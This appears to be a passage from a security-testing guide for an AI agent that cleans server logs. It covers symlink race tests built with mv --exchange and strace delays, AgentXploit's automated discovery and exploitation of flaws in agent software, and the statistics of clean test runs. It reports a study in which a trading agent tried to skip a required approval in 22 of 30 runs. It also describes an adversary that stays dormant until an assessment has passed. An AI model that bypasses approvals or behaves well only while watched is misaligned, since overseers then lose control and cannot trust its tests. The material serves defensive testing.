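| Path error | 145 |
| Write inside the project | 83 |
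| Held back before execution | 16 |
| Rejected when opening the file | 15 |

The 741 exceptions occurred because the directory briefly disappeared during each replacement and ShellPlan crashed while checking it. Crashing is safer than writing to the wrong place, but those rounds provide little evidence of what ShellPlan does when it reaches the write. ShellPlan completed a write in only 83 rounds. In the 15 rounds that ended in a rejection at the opening step, it evidently detected a change after it had approved the path. These 15 rounds are the best evidence that the protection works, but there are few of them.

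In one test in *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a study of agents that develop trading strategies, the agent tried to skip a required approval in 22 of 30 runs and never succeeded. The study does well to report the zero successes both out of all 30 runs and out of the 22 in which the agent tried.

The administrator can make every round count by preventing the directory from disappearing and by lengthening the gap. GNU `mv` has been able to swap two names in one step since version 9.5, so the path always leads somewhere. The tester, logged in as `shop`, can run this in `/var/log/shop`, where `link` points to `/srv/marker`:

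```
while :; do mv -T --exchange old link; done
```

Meanwhile, `strace` can delay each deletion in the clean-up script by a fifth of a second:

```
strace -f -e inject=unlinkat:delay_enter=200000 \
  /usr/local/sbin/tidy-shop-logs
```

The delay leaves plenty of time for the swap to happen just before the deletion. A few dozen rounds with this delay can reveal more than thousands in which the swap usually happens too early or too late.

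### AgentXploit's automated search

Administrators can test only for the faults they think of. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches an agent's source code for others. One model-driven agent, the Analyzer, looks for ways outside input could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command. It records the code that supports each route and the conditions an attack would need. A second agent, the Exploiter, then attacks a running copy of the software, using only a specified interface such as an uploaded file or a web request, and revises its attempts based on the response. A separate program checks protected files or other traces to decide whether the attack worked.

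The test set contained 72 publicly known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source projects, including ten in OpenClaw. The Analyzer and Exploiter weren't told what the vulnerabilities were. Averaged over three runs, they found and exploited 59.3% of them. Codex CLI, using the same model, exploited 38.4% with its default limits and 46.3% when allowed as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as AgentXploit. In the first run, AgentXploit failed on 29 vulnerabilities, 20 of them because the Analyzer missed the route.

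Some of the difference may come from persistence. Codex CLI ended 92 of its 216 default runs without a working attack, usually with much of its allowance unused. AgentXploit spent about seven and a half minutes per vulnerability, compared with one for Codex CLI. The model's training data may have included published descriptions of the vulnerabilities, which could have helped both tools, though AgentXploit's Analyzer did almost as well on 20 cases after the researchers renamed and moved the code.

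The success rates don't include false findings. Liang and colleagues checked all five candidates the Analyzer reported for one project, OpenHands. Two were vulnerabilities within the benchmark's scope, one was a real security problem outside it, and two were false. Five candidates are too few to estimate a general error rate, but they show why the administrator should reproduce each finding on the disposable machine before changing anything. The searches also found eight real vulnerabilities that weren't in the test set.

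Such a search is useful before the manual tests, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the setup is secure, since AgentXploit missed about four in ten known vulnerabilities. It also attacks through the software's own interface, so it isn't designed to find attacks in which a local user swaps directories.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a setup fails with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact formula:

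```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
```

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1% per run. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to safety tests of AI models and finds that ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes 29,956 clean trials.

For a nightly job to have less than a 5% chance of at least one failure in a year, the risk per run has to be below 1 − 0.95^(1/365), or about 0.014%. Showing this takes about 21,300 clean runs, or 58 years of nightly runs. The table shows the highest yearly risk consistent with different numbers of clean runs.

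| Clean runs | Highest plausible risk per run | Resulting risk over a year of nightly runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1.0% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 31% |
| 21,300 | 0.014% | 5% |

A company could run 21,300 tests faster on many machines, but the tests would have to be independent. Repeating the same log text mostly tests the same thing again. Kaur applies a standard correction for this, dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per text and ρ is the correlation between the results of those runs. With 30 texts, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs count as about 158 independent ones. If a tester makes 100 attempts and adapts each to the last response, Kaur counts the whole series as one trial.

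The tests also have to be able to detect a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for side effects if it reports none. Similarly, a test that monitors `/etc` but not the network can pass even if the agent makes unauthorized network connections.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no assessment, however long or well designed, can detect an attacker who does nothing until the system has passed it. An intruder who controls `shop` could leave the logs alone during the test period, for example. Continued monitoring helps. In one of Singh's experiments, a monitor that could permanently withdraw approval reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, although the agent also completed fewer tasks because the monitor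 sometimes stopped it.

### What to secure by design

One direct and one indirect test per configuration are enough to catch a mistake in a fixed permission, provided the administrator repeats them after every update. If `logagent` has no right to delete the logs, the kernel blocks every attempt, so running the same test 300 times on the same configuration gives no new information.

The company should use fixed limits to prevent any failure that an attacker could cause deliberately or that would be unacceptable even once. The agent should have no root access, no secrets in its environment and no route to outside servers, and file tools should act on the same open file they checked. Tests can show that one of these protections is broken, but passing every test doesn't prove that an attacker will never get past it.

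Repeated tests show roughly how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking an error in the logs or choosing `skip` when the disk is nearly full. A 1% error rate may be acceptable for these mistakes if someone reads the summary and can correct them the next day. The same rate would be far too high for deleting logs without a backup, so the company should confirm on the disposable machine that it can restore deleted logs.
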